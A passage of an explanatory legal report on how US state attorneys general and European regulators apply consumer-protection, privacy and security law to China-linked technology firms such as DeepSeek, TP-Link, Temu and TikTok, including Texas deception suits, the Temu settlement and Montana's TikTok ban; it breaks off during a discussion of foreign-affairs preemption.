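# Consumer Protection and Privacy Law in the Technology Rivalry with China

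## The laws, the regulators and the question at issue

Since 2023, privacy regulators, consumer authorities and American state attorneys general have used ordinary consumer and data-protection law against technology companies with ties to China. On 14 February 2025, for example, Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced an investigation of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek over its chatbot's privacy practices. He notified the company that its platform violated the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act. In the same statement, carried by CBS News, he threatened any company aligned with the Chinese Communist Party that tried to undermine American dominance in AI by violating Texans' rights and "illegally undercutting American technology companies".

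Paxton's announcement thus combined a privacy case with a trade grievance. The Texas act governs how a company handles personal data; it contains no rule against undercutting anyone, and Paxton cited none. The privacy claim can still be right, because an app that gives its users no way to delete their data breaks the act whatever the attorney general thinks about American dominance. But the trade grievance gives everyone outside his office a second explanation of the case. Enforcement of this kind could give public bodies a working ability to check what AI companies do, or it could make even their sound findings look like moves in a trade contest. The question at issue is which of these is happening. Since mid-2026 the case can be compared with state lawsuits against OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, under the same kind of statute.

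The main events up to early December 2026:

- June 2017: China enacts its National Intelligence Law.
- April 2024: The US Congress passes a law that forces TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American market.
- January 2025: Italy's data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.
- February 2025: Texas opens its investigation of DeepSeek.
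- May 2025: Ireland's data protection authority fines TikTok €530 million over Europeans' data and China.
- December 2025: Texas sues television makers including China's Hisense and TCL, in a run of cases that Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, describe.
- February 2026: Texas sues the shopping platforms Temu and Shein within days of each other, as Orrick's *State Attorneys General Update* (2026) records.
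- June 2026: Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).
- October 2026: Eight states sue OpenAI, as reported by Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*; Texas follows on 23 October.
- November 2026: California sues OpenAI over inadequate safeguards in developing its models, a suit covered in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

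### Consumer law

Every American state has a statute, called a UDAP law, against unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. The state's attorney general enforces it in state court. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2026) points out that attorneys general, unlike most civil litigants, can issue a civil investigative demand before any lawsuit, which is an order to hand over documents or answer questions.

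A deception claim alleges that what a company tells the public does not match what it does. The state usually does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Carter (2018) reviewed all the state statutes for the National Consumer Law Center in *Consumer Protection in the States* and found that only Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming required proof of knowledge or intent in every state enforcement action. An unfairness claim can cover harmful conduct even where the company made no false statement, but seven states then had no broad ban on unfairness.

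If the state wins, a court can order the company to change its conduct, repay consumers and pay civil penalties, and in some places can suspend its licence. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* adds that an attorney general may settle without filing a complaint, so a case can end before any judge has looked at the evidence. Carter found maximum penalties for a first violation of between $1,000 and $50,000 in most states, and no penalty in Rhode Island. These sums can add up to a large total when a state counts violations on an app with millions of users.

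These laws are useful for dealing with a new technology because they are broad enough to apply before a legislature has defined the wrong, but that breadth also leaves a lot open to dispute. By Carter's count, only about half the states let an agency write rules against emerging forms of deception. In the other states, an attorney general who thinks it is deceptive for a company not to disclose its engineers in Beijing has to persuade a court, case by case.

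European countries have consumer authorities with comparable powers. Some can also close a case without finding an infringement by accepting commitments, which are promises that a company offers and the authority makes binding.

### Privacy law

Privacy statutes regulate the handling of personal data directly, so a company can break them without having misled anyone. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, is the most demanding of them. National data protection authorities enforce it, and they can order a company to stop processing data and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The regulation also puts much of the burden of proof on the company, which must be able to show that it complies. Special rules apply to data transfers, which means sending personal data outside the EU or letting staff outside it read the data remotely.

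American state privacy acts require less. Under the Texas act, a company must disclose whether it processes consumers' data, let them opt out of collection and let them delete what it holds. The Texas Attorney General listed those duties when he put TP-Link, Alibaba, CapCut and other companies with Chinese ties on notice, and gave them thirty days to comply before he took further action. Morrison Foerster's *Texas Privacy Enforcement Marches On* reports that in a lawsuit under the act against Arity, an American data company, the state alleged that Arity processed sensitive data without notice or consent, did not tell people that it sold their data, and gave them no means of exercising their rights. None of these allegations depends on where a company comes from. A Chinese firm that corrected its notices and let consumers delete their data could comply with the act while still storing data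 in China.

Children's privacy law adds stricter rules. In Texas, the SCOPE Act bars digital services from sharing, disclosing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, and requires them to let parents control the account's privacy settings. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations*, the Texas Attorney General extends these protections to how minors interact with AI products. The companies under investigation there (Character.AI, Reddit, Instagram and Discord) are American.

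None of these statutes sets safety standards for AI models. Texas had no such law in February 2025, so Paxton used the privacy act, as *Texas AG opens investigation of DeepSeek* (2025) explains.

### Security law

Security law is based on risk, so officials do not have to prove that a company has done anything wrong. A legislature, a governor or a federal agency decides that a product is too dangerous and excludes it from government purchasing and staff devices, from telecoms networks or, as with TikTok, from a whole national market unless the owner sells. The company can seldom answer the objection by behaving better, because the objection is to its owner or to the government its owner answers to. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, mostly faced this kind of law.

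DeepSeek has faced both government device bans and a state investigation. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state-owned devices, and that the Pentagon, NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton barred it from his own office's devices on 28 January 2025, seventeen days before he announced his investigation.

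Shein faced the same two kinds of action a year later. Governor Greg Abbott put the retailer on Texas's list of prohibited technologies after a threat assessment by the state's Cyber Command. Then, on 20 February 2026, Paxton sued it under the Texas UDAP law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), over product safety and what it had told customers about their data. DLA Piper's *Texas AG sues Shein over alleged deceptive practices and data privacy risks* (2026) describes both actions. They are legally independent, so Shein could win the lawsuit outright and still remain on the list.

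### What Chinese law can require of a company

Most of these cases rest on the factual premise that the Chinese state can oblige a company to hand over data or otherwise help its intelligence services. Officials most often cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, under which any organisation or citizen must "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Article 14 entitles intelligence agencies to demand that help. Article 16 lets them question people and examine their files, and Article 17 lets them commandeer communications equipment and buildings.

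Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, examined the statute within weeks of its passage and was struck by its omissions. The law does not define "intelligence". It makes obstruction punishable by detention but does not distinguish obstruction from a failure to help. He found no clause that explicitly allows anyone to refuse a demand, and no procedure for suspending an improper one. A company may complain that an agency has exceeded its powers, though possibly only to the agency itself.

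Specialists disagree about how far the duty to assist goes. A draft of May 2017 named "enterprises" among those who must assist, but the final text has only "organisations". Tanner treats the change as a softening, but doubts its practical value to foreign firms. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for Sweden's national China centre, thinks the drafters chose the vaguer word to avoid leaving out any kind of organisation. The Jamestown Foundation (2024) goes further than the wording of Article 7, reading it as a prohibition on withholding data from the intelligence agencies. There is also some evidence the other way. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* noted that the draft data law would put security agencies through "strict approval procedures" before they consulted private data, and took this as a possible step towards limiting the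 intelligence law.

The most contested point is whether the law applies abroad. A Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, conceded the duty to assist but said that Beijing asks its companies to obey local law overseas. The Financial Times reported his remark together with a 37-page opinion that Huawei had commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted to American regulators. In a March 2019 post reprinted in the blog entry *Huawei*, the legal scholar Donald Clarke found Huawei's case unconvincing, but acknowledged that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported it. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* attacked the opinion's independence because Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary. Carlsson sees nothing in the law that would exclude the foreign subsidiaries of a Chinese parent company. The parent could instruct them,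 or replace their managers with Chinese citizens, whom the law binds wherever they live.

Her more important point is that the law confirms a practice that already existed, and that companies find it hard to refuse because of the party-state's power, whatever the statute says. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes the law as codifying existing practice. If that is right, much of this textual argument matters little, because a generous reading of Article 7 protects nobody and repealing it would not help much.

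The evidence that Beijing has this power is strong, but there is much less evidence that it has used it on foreign users of consumer apps. The Internet Governance Project's *TikTok and US national security* concluded that Chinese efforts to control ByteDance's subsidiaries were aimed at its domestic services. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) takes a middle position that seems the fairest. It holds that foreign ownership is not a threat in itself, but that Beijing's ability to compel companies by legal and extra-legal means is unique.

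The gap matters because different parties bear the burden of doubt in different kinds of action. A governor can ban an app simply because the power exists. Under the GDPR, a company that sends data to China has to show that the data stays protected there, so uncertainty about Chinese law counts against the company. An attorney general with a deception claim has a harder task, because he must identify something the company told consumers, or failed to tell them, and show that Chinese law made it misleading.

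### Oversight capacity and credibility

Oversight capacity means a public body's ability to check an AI developer's safety. It has five parts: legal authority over the company, access to information, the technical skill to judge that information, a remedy the body can enforce, and follow-up to see whether the company complied. A regulator can have some of these and lack the rest; for example, it can collect a very large fine even if no one on its staff has tested a model.

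Access is the obvious weak point when regulators investigate Chinese developers. Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* describes new decrees that give Beijing more power to counter foreign investigations, so a company that complies with a foreign regulator may run into trouble under Chinese law. Regulators everywhere are also short of technical skill. Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models, which would bring in that skill from outside.

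A regulator is credible to the extent that courts, companies, the public and other governments are ready to believe that its findings depend on conduct and not on nationality. Outsiders can't observe a regulator's motives, but they can check whether the official names the conduct and produces evidence of it, whether American companies face the same claim for the same behaviour, and whether the company can end the case by changing what it does, without changing its owner. It also helps when judges, or regulators in countries with less at stake, reach the same result, and when officials' public statements keep to the statute.

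Similar doubts arise outside China cases. Akin Gump's *State Attorneys General Flex New Muscle with Deceptive Trade Practices Laws* observes that UDAP enforcement has become more politically charged. The Institute for Legal Reform, which lobbies for businesses, the likely defendants, accuses attorneys general of using these laws to pursue national and even international policy agendas.

By these measures the DeepSeek investigation began unevenly. Paxton had clear authority and sought information where he could get it. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Announces Investigation into DeepSeek* (2025), he sent civil investigative demands to Google and Apple for their analyses of the app and the documents DeepSeek had filed with them. He also meant to examine DeepSeek's claim that its model rivalled OpenAI's o1. This was the only part of the inquiry that concerned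 the AI system itself, and the release mentions no plan to test the system. Nor did Paxton explain how the app broke the privacy act, as MediaPost's *Texas AG Demands Info From Google And Apple About DeepSeek* noted at the time.

Follow-up is harder to find. In July 2025 the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Leads Nation* listed protecting Texans from a Chinese AI company "that was violating Texas privacy law" among the office's results. Seven months later Bracewell and Syed reviewed the office's recent technology cases and named no suit against DeepSeek, but they did name many American and other non-Chinese targets, including Roblox, Sony, Google and Meta, which had settled with Texas for $1.4 billion. Paxton's enforcement record therefore looks more even-handed than his press release suggests.

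## How American states turn ties to China into a deception claim

Between 17 and 19 February 2026, Paxton's office sued four companies over ties to China, filing all the suits under the DTPA in Collin County, north of Dallas. None of the four has its head office in China. TP-Link Systems, which makes home routers, is a Californian company. Anzu Robotics sells drones from Austin. Lorex, a Canadian brand of home security cameras, has a Taiwanese owner, and PDD Holdings, the parent of the shopping platform Temu, has its principal offices in Dublin. Texas can bring a consumer suit against whoever sells to Texans, so it does not need to sue a company in China. It accuses TP-Link, Anzu and Lorex of hiding how Chinese their products are, which makes their apparent distance from China part of the case.

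### The steps of a DTPA claim

The DTPA forbids "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade, and adds a list of examples that does not limit the ban. King & Spalding's *Texas Attorney General Intensifies DTPA Enforcement Against Companies with Alleged Chinese Affiliations* (2026), a law firm's guide to the February suits, describes the provisions that matter. A case over ties to China puts them together in four steps:

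1. The state picks a public statement about the product. It can be a word such as "secure" or "private" in an advertisement, an assurance in a privacy policy, or a label naming a country of origin. The statute's examples include claiming qualities that goods do not have and using deceptive designations of geographic origin.
2. The state identifies a tie to China that the company left out, such as a supplier, a shared factory or exposure to the National Intelligence Law.
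3. The state argues that the omission would have mattered to a buyer. Under the statute's example on non-disclosure, the seller must have known the fact at the time and kept quiet in order to bring about a purchase that the consumer would otherwise have refused.
4. The court asks whether the statement could deceive "an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person", a test that the Texas Supreme Court has used since the 1970s.

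The state's hardest task is proving that the omission mattered. Unlike most deception claims, a claim under the non-disclosure example requires proof of both knowledge and purpose. Texas can avoid some of these difficulties by treating the same silence as a breach of the general ban, or by arguing that the word "secure" was misleading without the omitted fact.

Attorneys general often cite official blacklists to show that buyers would care about a company's ties to China. Paxton's petition against TP-Link notes that Governor Abbott had put the company on the state's list of prohibited technologies, according to Courthouse News' *Texas AG sues Wi-Fi company over links to China*. A listing is weak proof because it requires no finding of wrongdoing, but it gives a court some reason to think that an informed buyer would want to know about those ties. In this case, though, the listing came from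 another part of the same state government, only weeks before Paxton sued.

Texas's "credulous person" test helps the state much more than a reasonable-consumer test would, because a reasonable consumer is harder to mislead. Nebraska's attorney general argued from what "a reasonable consumer" would think when he sued Lorex under Nebraska law. In Texas, accurate small print may not protect a company, since a credulous person may not read it. But a defendant could argue that a buyer too unthinking to question the word "secure" might well have bought the router whatever the box said about its components.

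The Texas attorney general can sue whenever he has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the act and a suit would serve the public interest. King & Spalding confirms that he need not allege injury, even to seek penalties. He also does not have to prove reliance, meaning that a consumer believed the statement and acted on it. Such a suit is meant to stop misleading statements in the market, and compensation is secondary. Loss becomes relevant only if the state seeks restitution, which goes to identifiable people for actual damages.

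These rules also mean that Texas has to prove only that the exposure existed and that the company denied it or kept it from buyers. It does not have to show that Beijing ever took a user's data.

### Why they leave their privacy acts aside

In May 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton gave TP-Link and other companies thirty days' notice under the state's privacy act. His October 2025 inquiry into Lorex also concerned state privacy law, but he sued both companies under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) instead. Hudgins (2026), in *State AGs zero in on China‑linked data flows*, notes that neither the Texas suits nor Nebraska's allege a breach of those states' general privacy acts, and asks practising lawyers why.

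Peter Harvey, a former attorney general of New Jersey, said that claims under laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) are easier to prove, apply more broadly and carry substantial penalties. For some kinds of relief, potential harm is enough. Courts have also built up a body of decisions on these laws. Manisha Sheth, a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gave a more political reason. A breach of the Texas privacy act is "only a technical violation", while a deception case lets the state tell a jury a story about a company that misled people, and many attorneys general are elected.

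The limits of the privacy act give states another reason to allege deception instead. A router maker can comply with the act while buying every component in Shenzhen. It can also use the thirty days the act allows to correct its notices, but it cannot take back the claim that its routers are "secure" after selling a million of them.

The legal theory is older than the rivalry with China. Google agreed in 2022 to pay $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 states that its collection of location data had broken their consumer laws, and Sheth regards the Texas suits as an acceleration of the same approach. Google was accused of failing to disclose what it did with data, while much of the new litigation concerns a failure to disclose what a foreign government might one day demand. Paul Schwartz, a law professor at Berkeley, told Hudgins that this raises "very strong foreign-relations issues" for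 a state.

Deception claims are limited as a way to make products safer. A court can compare a company's statement with the facts without deciding how secure a router should be. If TP-Link stopped calling its routers secure and printed a warning about Chinese law on the box, much of the case against it would disappear without any change to the firmware.

### What each petition rests on

The four petitions mix allegations about how a product works with allegations about companies' owners, suppliers and past employment ties. An engineer can check how a product works by examining the device, but the allegations about ties may be true without showing anything about what the product does.

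The technical allegation against TP-Link is that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have repeatedly exploited flaws in its firmware, the software built into the router. CyberInsider reports that the petition cites work by Microsoft and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and mentions Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign. This evidence does not depend on the company's nationality, so an American brand with the same flaws and advertising would be open to the same claim. Because hackers can exploit a badly maintained router without any help from its maker, the hacking does not show that TP-Link cooperated with Beijing.

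The rest of Texas's case against TP-Link concerns the company's corporate structure and supply chain. TP-Link split from its Chinese counterpart in 2024. Texas alleges that nearly all of TP-Link's components still come from China, that it still runs research and manufacturing in Shenzhen and Dongguan, and that its Chinese subsidiaries have received state subsidies. Texas argues that these ties make TP-Link subject to China's National Intelligence Law, and that the company should have told users of its Kasa Smart and Tether apps that China might demand their data.

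Texas also objects to TP-Link's "Made in Vietnam" label, alleging that workers in Vietnam do only the final assembly. It wants the court to make the company write "Made in China" instead. King & Spalding finds it unclear how that would fit with the federal rules on origin marking, which US Customs and Border Protection administers. TP-Link could end up with a state order that contradicts its federal obligations.

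TP-Link calls the claims meritless. In a statement to Courthouse News, it described itself as an independent American company that the Chinese government neither owns nor controls. It said its founder and chief executive, Jeffrey Chao, lives in California and has never belonged to the Communist Party, and that it keeps American users' networking data on Amazon's servers. The statement answers the allegations about ownership and storage but does not specifically address the firmware flaws, which are the stronger part of the case.

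The dispute over Anzu is narrower and concerns its Raptor drones, which use designs licensed from DJI, the Shenzhen company that dominates the world drone market and appears on several American restriction lists. *Trojan Horse or Trade Dispute?* (Magill, 2026) reports that Texas calls them DJI drones with "a coat of green paint and an American label". The state alleges that Anzu was a front through which DJI kept selling in the United States despite existing and threatened bans. Anzu's chief executive, Randall Warnas, used to work for DJI. According to the petition, he acknowledged in a 2024 interview that the partnership took shape after American legislatures began to act against DJI.

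An expert could settle one technical allegation, Texas's claim that DJI still holds the cryptographic keys for the Raptor's firmware. A drone accepts an update only if the update carries a valid signature, so whoever holds the signing key can write software that the drone will run. Texas concludes that DJI, and through it the Chinese government, could alter the drones or extract data from them. Possession of the keys would prove that DJI had this ability, but not that it had ever used it.

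Anzu did not respond to Magill's questions about the suit. In its published security statement, Anzu says that it is entirely American-owned and that the drone stores data on its own memory card with strong encryption. This does not fully answer the point about the keys, because the firmware handles the data before it reaches the card. Anzu also cites the security certificates of its American software partner, Aloft, which Texas calls "a DJI-integrated platform".

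DJI said in 2024 that it owned no stake in Anzu, gained nothing from its sales and had no access to its customers' data (DroneXL, 2024). Texas alleges that DJI was paid for each unit, which accounting records should confirm or refute.

Even if Texas proves every link to DJI, it still has to prove deception, because licensing a foreign design is legal. According to DroneDJ (2026), the real issue is whether Anzu told consumers clearly and consistently about the extent of its relationship with DJI. Texas says that Anzu at first did not mention DJI even in its filings with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The state wants the court to order Anzu to tell the public that the Raptor T is a rebranded DJI drone. The order would protect few future buyers, since Anzu announced in the same week that it had stopped selling the Raptor line, blaming component shortages.

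Lorex once belonged to Dahua, a Chinese surveillance camera maker that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Dahua sold Lorex to the Taiwanese firm Skywatch but, according to the states, continued to supply its hardware. Texas alleges that Lorex sold its cameras as "safe, private, and secure" without disclosing its ties to Dahua. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025), filed five months before the Texas suit, presents the case most fully. It quotes the slogan "private by design" and describes advertising that placed cameras in children's bedrooms.

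Much of Nebraska's technical material is serious and does not depend on Dahua being Chinese. The state lists a 2017 flaw that exposed more than a million Dahua devices to remote control and received the highest possible severity score. Two flaws from 2021 let an attacker in without valid credentials. Dahua described the patch for them as a fix for "some tiny bugs" and waited two months to tell users what it was for.

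The flaws on the list are in Dahua products, and the evidence linking Dahua to particular Lorex cameras is thinner. The trade publication IPVM names Dahua as Lorex's manufacturer, and two models look nearly identical. Researchers in Kentucky who took apart one camera's firmware found a technician's login page on a domain registered to Dahua, though the complaint concedes that there is "nothing inherently nefarious about a login". To connect a flaw with a Nebraska buyer, the state would want to show that the buyer's model had it. That may be hard, since Dahua, according to IPVM, regularly fails to publish complete lists of affected models.

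Elsewhere the complaint relies on Dahua's nationality rather than on engineering. It argues that because Dahua is a Chinese military company, it "may be facilitating" a hacking technique in which intruders use a system's own tools to avoid detection, but no test of any camera supports this claim.

Nebraska's best argument for deception rests on a disclaimer in which Lorex told shoppers that its products were for consumers and businesses, not for the federal government or its contractors. Nebraska argues that the disclaimer shows the company knew of the security concerns, and that an ordinary reader would take it to mean the cameras were fine to use at home.

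In a September 2025 statement quoted in Captain Compliance's *Nebraska Takes on Consumer Privacy*, Lorex said it would contest the suit and had taken appropriate steps to protect customers' privacy. *State AGs May Extend Their Reach To Nat'l Security Concerns* (2025), a Law360 article by lawyers, objects more broadly to the Texas inquiry, which treated the use of Dahua's components as the source of the violation. The article warns that this theory would restrict companies if a court accepted it.

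Temu faces the most ordinary consumer claims of the four. Texas accused it of misleading shoppers with false reference prices, games and "free" items, of misrepresenting the quality and safety of goods, partly through its reviews, and of failing to protect personal data or give notice of breaches. A shopping site from any country could face these claims. Texas also alleges that Temu's app can bypass a phone's security and open a back door to private data, according to Texas Border Business' *Texas AG Targets Temu in New Lawsuit Over Alleged Privacy Violations*. Only the claim that Temu should have disclosed possible access by the Chinese government rests on the link to China. Paxton nevertheless called the app "Chinese Communist spyware" in his statement. Temu denies all the allegations.

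### The same claim in other states

Arkansas used this approach before Texas, suing Temu in 2024 under its deceptive practices act and its personal information law. According to the ABA Journal, Arkansas alleged that the app could change itself undetected after installation and override the privacy settings users believed they had chosen. Nebraska sued Temu in June 2025, and Kentucky followed. Iowa sued a year later, according to *Iowa sues Temu owner over data and fraud allegations* (Vimal, 2026).

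Nebraska has applied the theory furthest down the supply chain, to a distributor. In December 2025 it sued Resideo, an American company that distributes security products under the name ADI, for selling cameras by the Chinese companies Dahua and Hikvision without proper warnings about federal restrictions. The two sides settled in August 2026. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* (2026), the companies would stop all sales of both brands in the state. Accurate warnings would have fixed a failure to warn, so a complete halt to sales looks more like the result of a security ban, though no legislature or agency had to adopt one.

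In February 2026 Florida announced the Consumer Harm from International Nefarious Actors (CHINA) Prevention Unit to protect consumers, data privacy and economic security from threats by the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries. The state had already issued subpoenas to TP-Link and Lorex. Because the unit chooses its targets by their ties to particular countries, it will have some trouble persuading a sceptical court that it would have brought the same case against a company without those ties.

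When Missouri sued Lorex in 2026, the state's Attorney General announced the suit as the latest in a series of moves against the Chinese Communist Party, alongside a $24 billion judgment over Covid-19. Lorex has a Taiwanese owner, which makes the suit an awkward example of such a move.

### What a violation costs

The DTPA allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. If the conduct was calculated to take money from a consumer aged 65 or over, the court can add up to $250,000. It can also issue injunctions and make the defendant pay the state's legal costs.

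Because the ceiling applies to each violation, the maximum total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Suppose a company sold 50,000 routers in Texas with one misleading phrase on the box. The maximum is $10,000 if the phrase counts as a single violation and $500 million if every sale counts as one. Whoever sets the penalty must then weigh the seriousness of the violation, any earlier violations, the amount needed to deter future ones, the economic effect on the defendant, whether the defendant knew it was breaking the law, and anything else that justice requires. A large theoretical maximum therefore matters mainly because it puts pressure on the defendant to settle.

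Temu settled for $3 million in October 2026. That equals the maximum penalty of $10,000 for each of 300 violations, or the extra penalty for twelve older consumers. Rijo (2026) points out in *Temu faces $8m per failed audit under Texas data settlement* that the $3 million also includes the state's legal fees and investigation costs, which the agreed judgment does not list separately, so the penalty itself is smaller.

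The attorney general counted 82.4 million active Temu users in the United States in September 2023. If only one in a hundred of them lived in Texas, and each counted as one violation, the theoretical maximum penalty would be $8.24 billion. Temu is paying less than 0.04% of that. By comparison, Google's 2025 privacy settlement with Texas was $1.375 billion.

### What Temu must do, and who checks it

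The weight of the settlement is in its conduct rules, which run for four years. Temu has agreed to:

- keep Texans' personal data on servers in the United States that an American company owns and controls, within 180 days;
- block anyone in China from reading that data, with listed exceptions. It may still send what it needs to complete an order, such as a shipping address, according to Dunya News' *Temu agrees to $3 million settlement with Texas over data privacy claims* (2026);
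- hire outside firms every year to audit its data handling and to search the app's code for malware and spyware;
- have its goods tested every year for dangerous chemicals and materials, remove unsafe products, drop their sellers, notify Texan buyers and refund them in full.

Temu must pay Texas $8 million for each annual data audit that finds material noncompliance. There are two audits a year, one of the app and one of data handling, so by Rijo's account Temu would owe $16 million if it failed both. Dunya News gives the limit as $8 million a year. Either way, this is a strong term for Texas, which would have to prove 800 separate violations in court to win $8 million at the DTPA's maximum rate.

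The audits come closer to oversight capacity than anything else in these cases. They require a yearly technical inspection of a live product, which few attorneys general could conduct themselves, and failure carries a financial penalty. Texas called the app spyware in February, and the settlement now orders an examination that could show whether it is. The weakness is that Temu chooses and pays the auditors. A firm that wants to keep the contract has a reason to judge a doubtful case immaterial, which would save Temu $8 million.

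The judgment releases Temu from the claims about prices, promotions and reviews but sets no specific rules on any of these practices. Its data terms are detailed, and one depends on nationality because it requires the servers to have an American owner. A rule about encryption and access would have protected the data by regulating only conduct.

The settlement's deadlines may also not have started to run. They all count from the day the judge signs the judgment, and the signature line was blank in the copy Paxton published on 16 October.

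### Where the other cases stand

Temu's settlement was the first that any state had reached with the company over such claims, but Temu denied everything, so the settlement did not test the theory. The Nebraska case against Lorex has come before a judge. Courthouse News reports that both sides cited many conflicting rulings at a hearing in 2026, and that the judge did not rule that day and warned that a decision would take some time. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of regulation, lists the Texas suits against TP-Link and Lorex as under deliberation and records no event in either case after the filing. Trackers of this kind can lag behind the courts, so this is only modest evidence that the cases have stalled.

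The states have so far pursued DeepSeek mostly through American intermediaries. Paxton sent demands to Google and Apple, and Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, subpoenaed both companies in the spring of 2025 as part of an inquiry that included Alabama and Montana. Skrmetti asked for documents on the companies' decisions to remove and then restore TikTok, and on their hosting of DeepSeek and Manus, another AI service of Chinese origin.

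The attorneys general believed that hosting the apps broke state consumer law and federal law, according to Fox Business' *Republican AGs launch probe into Google, Apple over Chinese apps*. Skrmetti told the outlet that his inquiry rested "exclusively" on Tennessee law and concerned data privacy. Relying on state law kept him clear of the federal TikTok statute, which President Trump was declining to enforce, but the focus on data privacy left out how the chatbots behave. Apple and Google are easy to reach and hold useful records, but an app store does not have a developer's training data or internal safety tests.

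The Texas investigation of DeepSeek appears to have produced no suit, settlement or published finding. When the Texas Attorney General put TP-Link and the others on notice in May 2025, he cited the investigation as an earlier step in his campaign but reported no findings from it. King & Spalding's review of February 2026 and Hudgins's of March 2026 both cover the Texas suits against companies with Chinese ties, but neither lists DeepSeek as a defendant.

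The DTPA would have suited the part of that inquiry about DeepSeek's claim to rival OpenAI's o1, because deception cases usually start from a claim about what a product can do. To prove the claim false, Texas would have had to test the model.

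## TikTok in American courts and the limits on state power

Montana passed a law banning TikTok because of who owned it, and American states have also brought consumer suits over what the company told the public. The ban never took effect, while several of the suits are moving towards trial. Much of the difference comes from foreign-affairs preemption, the doctrine that bars states from acting in foreign-policy matters reserved to the federal government. The doctrine could also threaten the deception suits against companies with ties to China.

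### Montana's ban

In 2023 Montana became the first state to ban TikTok within its borders, effective 1 January 2024. Senate Bill 419 set a penalty of $10,000 for each time a user opened the app or had the chance to download it, and another $10,000 for each day the violation continued. TikTok or the app store would pay, not the user.

Montana's legislature placed its TikTok ban in the part of the state code on unfair trade practices and consumer protection. In court, the state defended it as a consumer law against harmful data practices. But the bill's preamble began by describing China as an adversary of the United States and Montana, and then discussed espionage. The ban would also become void if ByteDance sold TikTok to a company from a country that the federal government did not list as a foreign adversary, even if the app kept collecting the same data.

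TikTok and a group of its users sued. On 30 November 2023 Judge Donald Molloy granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law until the court can decide the case in full. In the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), he found that the challengers were likely to win on three constitutional grounds:

- **Free speech.** Molloy applied intermediate scrutiny, the test for laws that burden speech without targeting its message. The law must serve an important government interest, must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, and must leave people other good ways to communicate. He held that countering Chinese espionage was not an important *state* interest, because foreign affairs are a federal matter. The state had produced no evidence of a consumer-protection purpose, and the same legislature had passed a general data privacy act in the same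 session. He also noted that Meta collects similar data and that China could buy Montanans' data from brokers, so the ban might not protect them much.
- **Foreign affairs.** He found that the ban set out a foreign policy for Montana and probably conflicted with federal dealings with TikTok.
- **Interstate and foreign commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over this trade, and courts read that as a limit on the states even when Congress has not acted. Montana had no evidence of local benefits to set against the burden on commerce, and the clause about a sale discriminated openly against China.

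The state's evidence was thin, consisting mainly of news articles, including one about a "superuser" credential that reportedly let Chinese officials see any user's data. TikTok responded with sworn statements, including one that the company had never received a request from the Chinese government for American users' data.

Public statements by Montana's officials also hurt its case. Attorney General Austin Knudsen, who wrote the bill, told legislators that China thought war was inevitable and was using TikTok as "an initial salvo." Molloy treated such remarks as evidence of the law's real purpose, and wrote of a "pervasive undertone of anti-Chinese sentiment" in the state's case. A court may therefore use an official's rhetoric to decide whether the state had power to act at all.

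No appeals court reviewed the ruling. KTVH, a Montana television station, reports that the appeal had been on hold since May 2024 while the parties waited for the national fight over TikTok to be resolved. In January 2026 TikTok announced an American joint venture in which ByteDance keeps a minority share. The two sides dismissed the Montana case on 20 February, agreeing that the change of ownership had voided the ban, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Drops Montana-Ban Challenge After Joint-Venture Formation* (2026). Molloy's opinion remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, so other courts may follow or ignore it.

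### How foreign-affairs preemption works

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In most fields, a court looks for a federal statute that conflicts with the state law or leaves no room for it. In foreign affairs, a state law can be preempted even without such a statute. Three Supreme Court decisions set out the main ideas.

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon law that let people living abroad inherit only if their governments gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the money. In applying the law, Oregon's courts had begun to judge how communist governments behaved. The Supreme Court held that Oregon had intruded into foreign affairs. The Court did not rely on a conflict with any treaty or federal statute. Under *Zschernig*, a state may affect foreign relations only incidentally or indirectly.

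In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law because it conflicted with a federal statute. The law restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma. Congress then adopted its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. The Court found that the state law reduced the president's power to bargain, even though both governments wanted to put pressure on the same regime.

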